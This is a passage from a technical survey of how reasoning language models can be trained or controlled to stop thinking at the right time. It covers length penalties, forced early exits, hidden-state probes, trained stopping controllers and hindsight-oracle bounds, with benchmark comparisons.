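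Both models started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics questions but 20% to 40% off on other subjects. It scored about one point lower than a version of DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview that the researchers trained with a 4,096-token limit and no target. L1-Max matched that version, often with as little as half of L1-Exact's tokens, because it could stop early on easy questions. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean company's model with the same two rewards and budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. A target's weakness is that the user has to choose it before seeing how the reasoning goes.

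### Hard limits and the zone before them

A token limit doesn't change the reward for responses that finish within it, but a response cut off before it gives an answer gets no reward. Suppose training stops every response at 4,096 tokens. On a hard question, a model would have an 80% chance of being right after 8,000 tokens, but only 10% if it guesses after 4,000. Guessing gets an average reward of 0.10, while continuing gets zero. The model therefore learns to guess, and may still do so when a user later allows 30,000 tokens.

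Token limits mostly cut off responses to hard questions. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off Qwen3-1.7B on 90% of hard logic puzzles and 25% of easy ones. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* describes a training method that gives responses that hit the limit a reward of −1, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. This penalty discourages endless repetition, which affected about 10% of responses from the model being trained, but it further increases the incentive to guess hastily.

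Training with a token limit does not have to reduce accuracy. Peng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a 4,000-token limit and tested it with a limit of 16,384. It scored 25.2% on AIME 2025 using 8,879 tokens, about the same as a model trained without length control, which scored 25.0% using 11,202. The model had learned to write less but still went well past its training limit on hard problems. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute lost accuracy to poor optimization rather than to the simplicity of the penalty. With a plain limit and several changes to the training algorithm, they cut output by over 70% and exceeded the accuracy of earlier methods for shortening responses.

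*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes the limit gradual. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the following term is added:

- 0 for up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − L)/4,096 from there to 20,480 tokens
- −1 for a response that exceeds 20,480 tokens

A right answer after 18,432 tokens receives a reward of 0.5. Inside the penalty zone, every additional 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.24, as much as a 12-point drop in accuracy would, because the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by two units. A model that is making no progress should answer before the zone begins, because a wrong answer at that point receives −1 and an unfinished response receives −2.

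DAPO also tested leaving unfinished responses out of training, arguing that punishing sound reasoning for its length confuses the model. Leaving them out raised Qwen2.5-32B's AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%, and later adding the soft zone raised it from 38% to 41%.

Leaving unfinished responses out removes the pressure to finish, and it can even favour running on. An unfinished response has no effect on the model, but a wrong answer makes stopping at that point less likely. The model therefore learns to avoid answering questions it is likely to get wrong. Results in *VL Norm* (2025) fit this. On a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model, leaving out unfinished responses led to the longest responses of any method tested. A soft zone led to the shortest responses, which limited exploration and performance. Its benefit in DAPO may therefore not carry over to other settings.

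### Showing the model an earlier stop

All the rewards described so far compare complete responses, which differ in many ways besides length. A more direct approach is to cut a trace short, see what the model answers, and train on the result. Models rarely produce short responses on their own. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 answers to one mathematics problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and found hardly any with fewer than 1,000 tokens. Yet on MATH-500, the model kept about three-quarters of its correct answers when given only the first half of each trace.

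The JET method forces exits at regular intervals along complete traces and puts the full and shortened versions into the same training group. Its reward combines format, correctness, and a length bonus. Only correct answers receive the bonus, which declines steadily from the shortest correct answer to the longest.

In S-GRPO, Dai and colleagues use just one full trace per question and force exits at eight random points along it. The first correct answer along the trace gets a reward of 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, while wrong answers get 0. The penalty for a later correct answer therefore depends on how many earlier exits were correct, not on how many tokens lie between them.

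This reward can favor stopping while the risk of error is still high. Suppose there are two exits, with a 60% chance of being right at the first and 90% at the second, and an answer that is right at the first stays right. The first exit earns 0.60 on average. The second earns ½ in the 60% of cases where the first was also right and 1 in another 30%, for the same average of 0.60. Training should therefore favor neither answering with a 40% chance of error nor continuing until the chance is 10%. Further right exits between the two would lower the average reward for waiting.

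Wei and colleagues cut rollouts more selectively. An answer may first appear in the middle of a calculation, so their program starts there and moves forward one sentence at a time until the model can state the answer and close its reasoning. The program found an acceptable cut for 87% of the sampled traces.

The table shows each method's accuracy and average length, alongside results from the same training without shortened traces. The figures for Wei and colleagues count only thinking tokens.

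| Method and model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With shortened traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.9%, 6,091 | 61.1%, 4,801 | 63.3%, 3,462 |
| Han and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.5%, 5,199 | 76.0%, 4,396 | 75.2%, 3,956 |
| Dai and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.0%, 9,147 | 76.0%, 9,248 | 76.1%, 3,556 |
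| Dai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 81.9%, 8,293 | 82.3%, 8,150 | 84.3%, 4,922 |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 63.6%, 13,609 | 63.2%, 13,365 | 63.9%, 10,572 |

Much of the improvement in accuracy comes from reinforcement learning itself. S-GRPO gained 6.1 points on the 7B model and ordinary GRPO gained 6.0, so the early exits' contribution there was the 61% cut in length. JET was less accurate than ordinary training on the 7B model, and its outputs were only 10% shorter.

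S-GRPO's token savings also failed to replicate when another team, Wei and colleagues, used it to train three Qwen3 models. Traces grew longer on all three. On Qwen3-8B, thinking tokens rose by 9% and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The team used different training problems and harder benchmarks, which may explain the difference, but the large savings evidently depend on the set-up.

### Paying for progress

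*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang et al., 2025) rewards each part of a reasoning trace for how much it helps. Qu, Yang and colleagues divide the trace into episodes, which end where the model changes direction with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". After an episode, they force the model to give its best guess, and they estimate the chance that the guess is right. The bonus for the episode is the change in that chance, and it is added to the reward for the final answer.

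If the chance goes from 0.2 to 0.5, stays at 0.5 and then reaches 0.9, the three episodes earn 0.3, 0 and 0.4. The total of 0.7 is the final chance minus the initial one, so a trace with ten useless episodes in the middle would earn the same. The total bonus therefore doesn't penalize extra tokens. But the separate bonuses identify which episodes helped, which gives training information that a single score at the end can't provide.

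Qu and colleagues derive the bonus from *cumulative regret*, which adds up, over all episodes, how far the forced guess's chance of being correct falls short of the best achievable chance. Regret for a stopping rule, by contrast, counts only the payoff at the point where the model stops. If the best achievable chance is 0.9, every episode spent at 0.5 adds 0.4 to cumulative regret. Delay in finding the answer therefore increases the total, but further checking adds nothing once the guess is as good as it can be.

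The researchers trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and the 1.5B and 7B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. Compared with ordinary GRPO, their method raised accuracy two to three times as much and made the models about 1.5 times as efficient in their use of tokens. De Sabbata and colleagues' rational metareasoning reward also increases with progress but subtracts an amount for each token, so it does penalize checking that changes nothing.

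*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* calculates one penalty for a response that is too long and divides it among the steps, giving the largest shares to those that contributed least. Dividing the penalty doesn't change its total, but it makes training discourage most strongly the steps that the model could most safely leave out.

### Better stopping or shorter writing

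A model penalized for length can save tokens by stopping sooner or by shortening each step. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) reports that token penalties can eventually lead a model to drop its reasoning altogether. Its method counts paragraphs instead of tokens, so a model gets no extra reward for writing a step in fewer words, though it could still merge two paragraphs into one.

One way to separate the effects of terser writing and better stopping is to split each trace where the right answer first appears, since terser writing shortens the part before that point and better stopping shortens the part after it. The savings from Wei and colleagues' edited rollouts came mainly from the part after the answer, and the model also returned to its answer less often. An ordinary length penalty left these measures largely unchanged, but it cut total thinking by only 2% to 6% in their experiments, so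 there was little of either effect to measure.

A second test compares accuracy at equal lengths. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview under budget forcing. Because both models had to answer at about the same length, a better choice of stopping point can't explain much of the gap. L1 had learned to fit a solution into the available space, whereas budget forcing often cut the other model off in the middle of a step. L1 also used words of self-correction and checking about half as often in 512-token responses as in 4,096-token ones.

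There is also evidence that changing only when a model stops can shorten its responses substantially. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) raised the probability of the token that ends the output, without any training. This cut responses by up to 50% at the same accuracy, about as much as their version of GRPO with a length penalty. But small distilled models often get stuck in loops, and ending a loop is much easier than deciding whether a promising line of reasoning needs another thousand tokens. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, over 60% of wrong answers came from repetition, and the ending token was among the five most likely in 87.5% of the loops examined.

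The cleanest test would give the model the same prefixes before and after training, all taken from the original model's traces. Because the text is identical, any change in how often the model produces the end-of-thinking marker would reflect a change in the stopping decision alone. Comparing forced exits from those prefixes with continuations by the original model would show whether the additional stops occur where more reasoning no longer improved its answers enough to justify the extra tokens.

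## Stopping rules trained on a model's internal states

A length penalty changes what a model writes as well as when it stops. Another approach leaves the model frozen and trains a *stopping controller*, a small component that monitors the model's reasoning and determines when to cut it off. The controller can stop well only if the model's text or internal activity indicates how likely the model is to answer correctly now, and how much that likelihood would rise with further reasoning.

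### What hidden states reveal about the answer

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, and uses it to calculate the probabilities for the next token. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from hidden states without changing the model. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an answer reached partway through a trace was correct.

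The researchers cut traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece contained an intermediate answer, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash compared that answer with the correct one. The probe received only the hidden state at the end of each piece. A weighted sum of the numbers in that state was often enough to predict well whether the answer was correct, so this information was easy to extract.

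The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes scored 0.84 on MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, and 0.82 on GSM8K, but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, they scored above 0.9 on AIME problems. The probabilities they predicted for the 8B model on MATH differed from the actual share of right answers by about 3 percentage points on average. Stopping once the probability passed a threshold saved up to 24% of tokens with no loss of accuracy.

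A probe can even say something about an answer that the model hasn't written yet. After the first 10% of the paragraphs leading up to an answer, accuracy for the 8B model on MATH was 14 points below its peak of 79%. (Most intermediate answers from strong models are right, so a probe that always predicted success could do well too.)

The probes transferred poorly between subjects. One trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH but 0.56 on the logic puzzles, which is close to guessing. On AIME, the probabilities from probes trained on easier mathematics were off by 25 to 28 points on average, compared with 10 for a probe trained on AIME. A threshold that keeps errors rare on one benchmark may therefore not keep them rare on another.

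A high AUROC can also be misleading. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that trace length, answer form and problem difficulty all predict correctness, so a probe can score well by detecting only these. Such a probe would recognize easy questions without detecting when an answer becomes right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that pass text through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty. But they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question, which is closer to what a stopping rule needs.

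*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses probes to find the sentence at which a model settles on its answer, and forces an exit there. On every dataset that the probes had not been trained on, exiting at that sentence preserved more accuracy than exiting at a fixed position based on the average trace. The difference was largest on AIME 2025, where traces are long. The probes must therefore have detected something about the individual trace, even if part of what they detected was the problem's difficulty.

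### Do models "implicitly know" when to stop?

If a model's hidden states show that its answer is right, the model might also use this information to stop, under the right conditions. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that models have an implicit ability to stop at the right time, but that ordinary sampling hides it.

They first measured how early the correct answer appears by dividing the step number where it first occurs by the total number of steps. An answer that first appears in step 10 of 40 gives a ratio of 0.25. On MATH-500, more than half of the correct responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DeepScaleR and Qwen3-8B continued past the step where the answer first appeared. In one example, the correct answer appeared after 500 tokens and the model wrote another 452. The ratio requires an answer key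 and leaves out responses that end on a wrong answer. It also counts all later checking as waste, even when the model had good reason to check.

Huang and colleagues then searched for traces to which the model assigns high probability. Their program keeps m partial traces at a time. At each step, it extends every trace with each of its 2m most likely next tokens, which gives 2m² candidates (32 when m = 4), and keeps the m candidates with the highest average log probability per token. A trace is finished when the end-of-thinking marker appears among the most likely next tokens. A variant ranks candidates only by the probability of their latest token.

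They tested both on 100 MATH-500 problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a limit of 10,000 tokens:

| Method | Accuracy | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,419 tokens |
| Search by average probability | 92% | 2,609 tokens |
| Search by latest token | 79% | 2,129 tokens |
| Search by latest token, marker must rank in the top half | 89% | 2,609 tokens |

As the search by average probability widened, the marker consistently ranked first among the candidates when it appeared, but in the search by latest token, its rank got worse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model is confident about ending good traces, but that ordinary sampling rarely produces them.

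However, the search may simply select better traces, since it changes the text as well as the stopping point. A model that is confused or about to change direction tends to write less predictable text, so a search for predictable text will favour clean solutions, which need less checking. The method may also partly explain the marker's high rank, because a search that selects for probable tokens will tend to end where the marker is probable.

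The gain over ordinary sampling is also uncertain. The 84% baseline used a temperature of 1.0, and elsewhere Huang and colleagues report 91.6% for the same model on all of MATH-500 without any search. The best evidence for their claim is in the last two rows of the table, where accepting the marker only when it ranked in the top half raised accuracy by 10 points. The marker's rank therefore carried some information about whether stopping was wise. But the rule also made responses longer, and later stopping could explain part of the gain.

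Brown and colleagues tested more directly whether the marker's probability is higher at good stopping points by keeping the text fixed. They used 17,899 prefixes from Qwen3-4B's ordinary traces on MATH-500, and counted a stopping point as good if the answer was right and stayed right at every later forced exit. The marker's probability distinguished good stopping points from the rest with an AUROC of 0.53. Among prefixes of equal length that already gave the right answer, the AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing.

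Brown and colleagues then trained the model to produce the marker at better points, using only 1,000 traces from 50 problems. On the same prefixes, the two scores rose to 0.83 and 0.70. Because so little training was enough, the model probably already had much of the information. This supports the claim that a model's internal activity contains information about when to stop, but that the model makes little use of it when it stops naturally. Huang and colleagues make a stronger claim. Brown and colleagues did not test the high-probability traces that the search finds, where the marker could still be informative.

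The traces found by searching are useful for training. Huang and colleagues used SAGE, a version of their search that extends traces by whole steps, to generate two of the eight answers in each GRPO group, and added no length penalty. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached 92.0% accuracy with 3,219 tokens after ordinary GRPO, and 93.0% with 2,141 after GRPO with SAGE. On AIME 2025, the results were 38.4% with 10,123 tokens and 38.0% with 6,583. Training can therefore shorten traces considerably without a length penalty if the group includes short, successful examples for the model to imitate.

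### Training a controller on the payoff

A probe with a threshold uses only the current answer to decide when to stop. Ehab and colleagues proved that this is not always enough for the best stopping rule. Their method, OS-Pruner, trains a controller to maximize the payoff A − λL directly.

The researchers first recorded traces from the frozen model on about 40,000 competition problems, leaving out traces that didn't finish within 15,000 tokens. They forced the model to stop thinking and answer after every paragraph. To prevent it from reasoning further in the answer section, their program wrote the opening of the final answer box, so the model had to fill it in at once. A grader marked each answer right or wrong, which gave the payoff of stopping there.

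The controller computes a probability of stopping from the hidden state at the end of each paragraph. It consists of one new layer and retrained copies of the model's last two layers. Training uses the controller's expected payoff on each recorded trace. Suppose λ is 10⁻⁵ and a trace has three paragraphs of 500 tokens, with forced answers that are wrong, right and right. Stopping after the first, second or third paragraph earns −0.005, 0.990 or 0.985, respectively. If the controller stops with probability 0.2 after the first paragraph and 0.5 after the second, it ends at the three points with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, for an expected payoff of 0.789. Lowering the first probability to 0.1 would raise the expected payoff to 0.888, so training lowers that probability.

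Since the recorded trace includes the outcome of every possible stop, the program never needs to generate new text as the controller changes. If every forced answer on a trace is wrong, stopping at the first paragraph gives the highest payoff. The controller can therefore learn to stop early on questions the model is unlikely to answer correctly, unlike a rule that waits for high confidence.

When Ehab and colleagues trained with a small λ from the start, the controller got stuck at almost never stopping. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this kind of training fails. If p is the probability of stopping at a given point, the training signal at that point is proportional to p(1 − p) times the probability of reaching it. Since p(1 − p) is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5, a controller that almost never stops learns very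 little. Ehab and colleagues avoided this by starting with a fairly high λ, which favors early stopping, and lowering it in stages. At each stage the controller learned to wait longer, and accuracy rose.

The table gives their main results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The AIME column combines the 2024 and 2025 problems.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural stopping | 88.7%, 1,219 tokens | 77.4%, 3,377 tokens | 48.0%, 9,873 tokens |
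| Probe for correctness, with threshold | 87.5%, 724 | 76.9%, 2,247 | 47.9%, 9,846 |
| Prediction that the answer won't change | 86.6%, 708 | 76.6%, 2,348 | 47.5%, 9,500 |
| Second model's judgment | 87.6%, 528 | 76.5%, 2,027 | 45.3%, 8,602 |
| OS-Pruner | 88.0%, 496 | 78.1%, 1,325 | 47.1%, 9,190 |

The correctness probe had the same architecture as OS-Pruner, so the difference between them comes from the training objective and the threshold. On MATH-500, OS-Pruner saved 61% of tokens and the probe saved 33%. But each entry shows the setting that scored best on that benchmark, out of eight for OS-Pruner and five for the others. The three OS-Pruner results come from controllers trained with different values of λ, so no single controller produced all three.

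OS-Pruner also shortened traces from DRPO-7B, a version of the same model already trained with a heavy length penalty. On MATH-500, the average trace length fell from 1,096 tokens to 807 with accuracy almost unchanged at 85.7%, so the length penalty had not removed all the unnecessary reasoning. But on AIME, the best-scoring setting halved the length and cut accuracy from 44.4% to 36.9%.

### A lower bound on the regret of natural stopping

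These results give a first estimate of the regret of natural stopping, the payoff it loses compared with the optimal rule. Nobody knows the optimal rule for a real model, but by definition it does at least as well as any other rule that uses only the prefix. So if a controller beats natural stopping by some amount, the regret is at least that large.

Take λ = 10⁻⁵, or one percentage point of accuracy per 1,000 tokens. On MATH-500, the payoffs are:

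- natural stopping: 0.774 − 0.034 = 0.740
- OS-Pruner: 0.781 − 0.013 = 0.768

The regret of natural stopping is therefore at least about 0.028 per question, equivalent to 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. About three-quarters of this comes from saved tokens. On AIME, natural stopping scores 0.381 and OS-Pruner scores 0.379, so the controller gains nothing, and the calculation doesn't show whether natural stopping has any regret there. On GSM8K, the two scores are practically equal.

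The lower bound on regret depends on the per-token penalty λ. With the same MATH-500 results, it is 0.007 at λ = 0 and 0.21 at λ = 10⁻⁴. It also depends on the controller. The one that Ehab and colleagues trained with λ = 10⁻⁵ scored 81.0% on MATH-500 with 1,887 tokens, which raises the bound at that λ to 0.051. On AIME, the same controller did worse than natural stopping by 0.010. An optimal rule could never do worse than natural stopping, so OS-Pruner is at least 0.010 below optimal on these hard problems. An upper bound on the regret would require a hindsight oracle.

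The most serious weakness of the calculation is that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had to give a short answer even after its full trace. When the model could keep working in the answer section, natural stopping scored 91.8% on MATH-500 with 3,759 tokens in total, and the λ = 10⁻⁵ controller scored 88.6% with 2,195. With that penalty per token, the payoffs are 0.880 for natural stopping and 0.864 for the controller, a difference of 0.016. The controller would have the higher payoff only if the penalty for 1,000 tokens were more than about two percentage points of accuracy. The bound of 0.028 therefore applies when the model has to answer as soon as its trace ends, which is not how people normally use it.

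The comparison is fairer on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which gives short answers even when it is free to write more. Its traces on MATH-500 averaged 1,126 tokens. On this model, the λ = 10⁻⁵ controller gained only 0.003 over natural stopping on MATH-500 and lost 0.014 on AIME.

### Four predictions that work at any price

OS-Pruner needs a new round of training for each token price. Ni and colleagues avoid this with BELT, which first predicts what would happen if the model stopped or continued, and only then decides. A probe reads the frozen model's hidden states and estimates four probabilities:

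| Prediction | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Right now | The chance that an answer given at this point is right |
| Right at the end | The chance that the answer is right if the trace runs to its natural end |
| Right later | The chance that a right answer is available at some later point, even if the model then loses it |
| Same at the end | The chance that the answer at the natural end is the same as the answer now |

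Together these distinguish situations that a single confidence score would not. If the current answer is probably wrong, the model should usually continue when a right one is likely later, but more reasoning is wasted when the answer will probably stay the same. If the current answer is probably right but likely to change, the model should stop and give that answer.

If the model is frozen and the sampling settings stay the same, the probabilities don't depend on the penalty per token, λ, because λ changes the value of an outcome and not its likelihood. Suppose an answer given now has a 70% chance of being right, and finishing the trace would raise this to 90% with 4,000 more tokens. At λ = 10⁻⁵ the penalty for those tokens is 0.04, which is less than the 0.20 gain in the chance of being right, so finishing is better. At λ = 10⁻⁴ the penalty is 0.40, so answering now is better.

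To train the probe, Ni and colleagues made the model stop and answer every few paragraphs along recorded traces, then graded the answers. They then fitted a rule that uses the probe's predictions to decide when to stop, with the same payoff as OS-Pruner. The simplest version for Qwen3-1.7B has six parameters and can be refitted on a CPU when the penalty for longer reasoning changes. When the penalty is low, this rule depends mostly on how long the trace already is. When it is high, the rule stops the model if finishing the trace is unlikely to improve on the current answer.

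Ni and colleagues also compared simpler rules that use the same probe. The payoffs below are for Qwen3-1.7B at λ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, averaged over questions from five mathematics benchmarks not used in training.

| Rule | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Natural stopping | 0.627 |
| Stop when "right now" passes a threshold | 0.621 |
| Stop when "right now" is close enough to "right at the end" | 0.650 |
| Combine all four predictions and the length | 0.666 |

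A confidence threshold did no better than natural stopping at this penalty for further thinking. A rule that also considered what would happen at the end recovered most of the difference between the threshold and the full rule. Ehab and colleagues used an artificial problem to prove that a threshold can fail, and here it falls short on ordinary questions. A version that uses the probe's internal representation instead of the four probabilities achieved a reward of 0.669, so the regret of natural stopping is at least 0.042 in this setting. Ni and colleagues also used short forced answers, but they included only questions with whole-number answers, and Qwen3-1.7B still scored 92% on the included MATH-500 questions with natural stopping. The short answers therefore probably distorted this comparison much less than they distorted Ehab and colleagues' comparison.

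Predicting whether the answer would stay the same improved the payoff at all five penalties tested for continued thinking, though by less than 0.01. Predicting whether the model would reach a right answer at some later point helped mainly when accuracy had to stay close to its original level, increasing the savings by about two percentage points.

With no loss of average accuracy on the five benchmarks, BELT saved 41% of tokens with Qwen3-1.7B and 51% with OLMo-3-7B-Think, while OS-Pruner saved 26% and 46%. The researchers had to rebuild OS-Pruner because its code was not public, and its savings on Qwen3-1.7B varied widely between training runs. When they allowed accuracy to fall by one point, the two methods saved nearly the same share of tokens on Qwen3-1.7B, 46% and 45%. BELT's advantage is clearer in training, which took about 55 times less computing on OLMo-3-7B-Think than training five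 OS-Pruner controllers with different token penalties.

These savings come from settings picked using the test results, so an operator who has to choose a setting in advance might do slightly worse. With settings chosen on separate questions and a one-point loss allowed, one version of BELT saved 41% to 44% of Qwen3-1.7B's tokens and stayed within the allowed loss in all three training runs. Although its probe had no training on code, the same version also saved 38% of the model's tokens at a one-point loss on older problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

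### Training the marker itself

A controller has to run alongside the model. Settle, Brown and colleagues' method, instead trains the model's own end-of-thinking marker, so the trained model stops through ordinary sampling and needs no extra component.

The training labels come from forcing the model to stop thinking and answer at up to 40 points along each recorded trace, then finding the point after which its answer never changes. The training target is to continue before that point and to stop from then on. At all other tokens, a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model. Without this penalty, Qwen3-4B produced repeated markers or no final answer, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was 0.03%.

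The targets can be computed without knowing the correct answers, because they compare the model's answers only with one another. If the model keeps a wrong answer until the end, it learns to stop at that answer too, which saves tokens without reducing accuracy. But the targets don't account for the number of tokens used, so the model learns to continue whenever its answer will still change, even if the change is 10,000 tokens away. An adjustable weight on stopping partly makes up for this by making the model more or less likely to stop.

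With a limit of 16,384 tokens, Settle reduced Qwen3-4B's average response length on MATH-500 from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, while accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. For Qwen3-8B, length fell by 39% and accuracy by 0.2 points. The models could write their final answers freely, which avoids the main weakness of the OS-Pruner calculation. At λ = 10⁻⁵, Qwen3-4B's payoff rose by 0.014, from 0.904 to 0.918. Because Settle changes the model's parameters, this gain isn't strictly a lower bound on the original model's regret. However, Settle penalizes other changes, so better stopping is the most likely cause of the gain.

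Brown and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the same traces, cut at the first point where the answer became stable. This model scored 87.5% with 2,345 tokens, while Settle, with a stronger weight on stopping, scored 93.6% with 2,355. Unlike imitation, Settle labels many acceptable stopping points in each trace and otherwise leaves the model's writing mostly unchanged.

The savings carried over to other benchmarks more reliably than the accuracy did. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, Qwen3-4B used 36% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 66.6% to 70.4%. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, it used 49% fewer tokens but its accuracy fell from 48.2% to 44.5%, a loss that outweighs the savings at λ = 10⁻⁵.

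Generating fewer tokens doesn't always reduce time proportionally. When one processor handled one problem at a time, the typical response time fell from 13.3 to 7.7 seconds, but when it handled 32 at once, the total time for 100 problems fell by only 7%.

### One controller for agents

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching a shop and clicking on products. It may reason before each action, so a single task can involve many decisions about when to stop reasoning. The company running the model may keep its hidden states private. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) presents StreamStop, a controller that needs only the text of the reasoning. A small frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads the text as it arrives, and the controller uses the small model's hidden states to decide when the agent should stop reasoning and act.

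A single action usually has no answer key, so the training target is whether the agent would take the same action now as after its full reasoning. The reward for a matching action is multiplied by a discount γ every 16 tokens. With γ = 0.99, waiting for another 160 tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a match by a factor of at least 1.106, for example from 80% to 88.5%. The controller receives γ as an input, so one controller can serve users who want different balances between speed and care.

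In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Qwen3.8-27B completed 43.0% of tasks with full reasoning and 42.8% with StreamStop at γ = 0.99, which used 42% fewer reasoning tokens. With a fixed limit that used about as many tokens as StreamStop, the model completed 39.0%. StreamStop was less useful in ScienceWorld, a text game with scientific tasks. The model completed 52.1% of tasks with full reasoning and 49.2% with StreamStop, which cut its reasoning by about half. With a fixed limit, it completed 50.1% and used far fewer tokens than with StreamStop. These differences in completion rate are within the variation between runs, so there was no evidence that adapting to the text helped on this task.

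Ni and colleagues applied their mathematics-trained BELT controllers, without further training, to an agent based on OLMo-3-7B-Think. In ScienceWorld, the controllers cut thinking tokens by 85% without lowering the score. Thinking mattered much more in ALFWorld, a game about household tasks, where it raised the success rate from 4.5% to 33.6%. The best version saved 20% of tokens there without lowering success, but the margin of error was almost as large as the saving.

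Matching the action the agent would take after full reasoning is a weaker goal than choosing a good action, because full reasoning can lead to a mistake. Oh and Lee reduced this problem by training only on episodes where the agent succeeded. But an agent that stops early may take a different action and reach situations that never occurred in those episodes, where the controller's judgments are less reliable.

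## How far natural stopping is from the best achievable rule

The controllers in the previous section give a lower bound on the regret of natural stopping, and a *hindsight oracle* gives an upper bound. Researchers force exits at many points along a recorded trace, check each answer against the answer key, and use the best one as the oracle's result. No real stopping rule that chooses among the same exits can beat the oracle, because it has to decide without the answer key or the rest of the trace.

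### Choosing the best exit afterwards

Song and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Thinking stop and answer after every sentence of its reasoning traces. Their oracle counts a problem as solved if any of these forced answers is right. On four mathematics benchmarks, it reduced the error rate from 14% to 6% and used 54% fewer thinking tokens. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right software tools, it reduced the error rate from about 12% to 5% with 89% fewer tokens. In one tool problem, which asks for the area and perimeter of a circle, the forced answers at some points in the trace contained the right calls. The model then debated whether a circle has a perimeter, and forced answers after that contained wrong calls.

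Song and colleagues also built ThinkBrake, a stopping rule that does not need the answer key. At the end of each sentence, it stops the model if the end-of-thinking marker is at least about 90% as probable as the most likely other token. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, this saved 19% to 34% of thinking tokens on the four mathematics benchmarks. But it lowered average accuracy by almost 6 points, whereas the oracle raised it by 8. Nearly all of the loss was on AIME problems. With Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, average accuracy across six benchmarks hardly changed, and the savings were 16% and 8%.

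On AIME, ThinkBrake failed in 16 cases where the oracle succeeded, and it stopped earlier than the oracle in only two of them. Song and colleagues conclude that the errors come from faulty reasoning after the solution, not from premature stopping. This doesn't follow, because a stop can come after the oracle's exit and still be premature. If a trace is right early, wrong in the middle and right at the end, stopping in the middle loses the correct final answer. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy was 10 points higher with full traces than with ThinkBrake on the 2024 AIME and 13 points higher on the 2025 AIME, so some of the traces that ThinkBrake cut would have ended on the right answer.

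*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, an audit of stopping methods from November 2026, covers more models and subjects. Its oracle picks the smallest of 12 token budgets, between 512 and 32,768, that gives a right answer. On mathematics and science, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.894 with the oracle, 0.824 with full reasoning and 0.381 with no thinking. The table shows accuracy with full reasoning and then with the oracle, in percent.

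| Model | Mathematics and science | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4 → 89.4 | 51.0 → 62.4 | 61.1 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2 → 86.5 | 42.4 → 51.8 | 56.9 → 68.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1 → 89.1 | 53.0 → 62.4 | 63.5 → 74.3 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.6 → 85.3 | 38.2 → 51.4 | 54.0 → 73.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.4 → 70.3 | 41.5 → 44.3 | 55.9 → 60.9 |

The largest gain, 19 points, is for R1-Qwen3-8B on factual questions. One of the two benchmarks in that column has only yes-or-no questions, and the other is multiple choice. A model that switches between answers on such questions will often give the right one at some point by chance.

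### How luck raises the oracle's score

Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and makes an independent guess at each of 12 budgets. All 12 guesses are wrong with probability 0.75¹², or about 3%, so the oracle finds a right answer 97% of the time. Every real stopping rule is right 25% of the time. The oracle appears to show that better stopping could add 72 points of accuracy, but it could add none. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the general formula for picking the best of k independent attempts, each right with probability q:

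1 − (1 − q)^k

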